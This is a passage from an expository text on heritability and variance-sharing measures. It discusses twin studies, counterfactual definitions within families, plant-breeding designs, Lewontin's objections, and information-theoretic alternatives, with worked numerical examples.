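Twin studies estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. In the encyclopedia's example, the correlations for height are 0.95 and 0.55, so heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. For comparisons within families, Lei and colleagues keep the parents' genes fixed and redraw only which of those genes the child inherits. Without interactions between genes and environment, the result is exactly half the twin estimate, or 0.4 here, because it leaves out genetic differences between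 families. With the threshold, this relation no longer holds, and the counterfactual value within families is 0.58 while the twin estimate is 0.38.

One can also imagine replacing a child's genes with those of a child from an unrelated family while keeping the parents who raise it, as in an adoption. Lei and colleagues show that the resulting index can exceed 1 if a sibling's genes also affect the child and their effect tends to offset that of the child's own genes.

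In plant breeding, the trait is usually a variety's average over many plots, so its heritability depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose the variances due to genes, environment and their interaction are each 1, the noise variance in a single plot is 4, and breeders grow each variety on four plots in each of four environments. The usual formula gives a heritability of 0.67. The counterfactual definition gives 0.80 if those four environments are the only ones of interest, and 0.71 if they are a random sample. With one plot per environment instead of four, the 0.80 falls to 0.50, even though the genes have the same effects.

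The new definition answers one of Lewontin's complaints because it includes interactions that the usual measures leave out. It also requires researchers to specify which genes they imagine changing and what they hold fixed. It still depends on the population, which Lei and colleagues consider desirable because heritability is meant to describe a population.

### Describing variation instead of strength

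Lu and Bourrat make a similar reply to Lewontin. They borrow a distinction between actual difference makers, which vary in a population and produce differences there, and potential ones, which would produce differences if they varied. In a field of clones, genes are only a potential difference maker, so 0 is the correct value for their contribution to the variation. This answers the complaint that shares change from one population to another, because a description of a population should change when the population does. Accepting this reply also means conceding that a share does not measure a cause's strength.

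They also give heritability a more practical meaning, as the effect that removing all genetic differences has on the variance. In a version of their plant example without interactions, giving every plant the same genotype removes 60% of the variance, whichever genotype it is. In the version with interactions and all three temperatures equally common, giving every plant g1 removes 66% and giving every plant g2 removes 34%. The average of the two is 50%, which equals the broad-sense heritability.

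This use also fits Northcott's definition, because he allows the outcome to be the variance itself. His example is a supplier whose customer wants plants of uniform height. For that supplier, a share of variance measures the strength of a cause if the planned change would remove all variation in that cause. If there are interactions, the supplier must also know the value at which the cause will be fixed.

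### Replacing variance with another quantity

Measures of uncertainty other than variance can also be divided. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, interprets heritability as a cause's range of influence, which researchers have measured with information theory. Janzing and colleagues also allow entropy in place of variance.

Measuring information instead of variance still gives a result that depends on the population. If G and E are normal, learning G provides ½ log₂(Var(Y) / Var(E)) bits of information about Y = G + E. That is 0.5 bits when E has a variance of 1, about 0.21 bits when it has a variance of 3, and 0 bits in a field of clones. Entropy also may not reflect the size of an effect. A fair coin toss that determines how much someone receives contributes one bit whether the amounts are £1 and £2 or £1 and £1 million.

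Reporting the variance without dividing by the total solves part of the problem, because G then contributes 1 whether E has a variance of 1 or 3. But G still contributes 0 among clones, who all have the same G, and if G and E interact, its contribution still depends on the environments in the population. Only a measure of the change in the outcome, such as Northcott's, gives the effect of a cause that does not currently vary.

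Janzing and colleagues consider whether their train example should measure expected delay instead of uncertainty. They argue that a railway should study the two separately, because a large expected delay is a flaw in the schedule, while a large variation in delay points to problems in operating the train. Suppose train A always adds 20 minutes on top of its variable delay. The three trains' shares of the variance in train C's delay stay the same, but removing the fixed delay would bring C in 20 minutes earlier every day. The shares are useful to a railway investigating why its trains are unpredictable, but a passenger who wants to arrive sooner needs to know the average delays.

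Anyone who can compute a noise-based index from structural equations can also compute the effects that Lewontin and Northcott ask for, because the equations include the norm of reaction. For example, the shares of variance that Gao and Zhao estimated for education do not show how much another year of school would raise anyone's income, but one can compute that effect from the equations behind the shares, under the same causal assumptions, separately for men and women and for each level of education.
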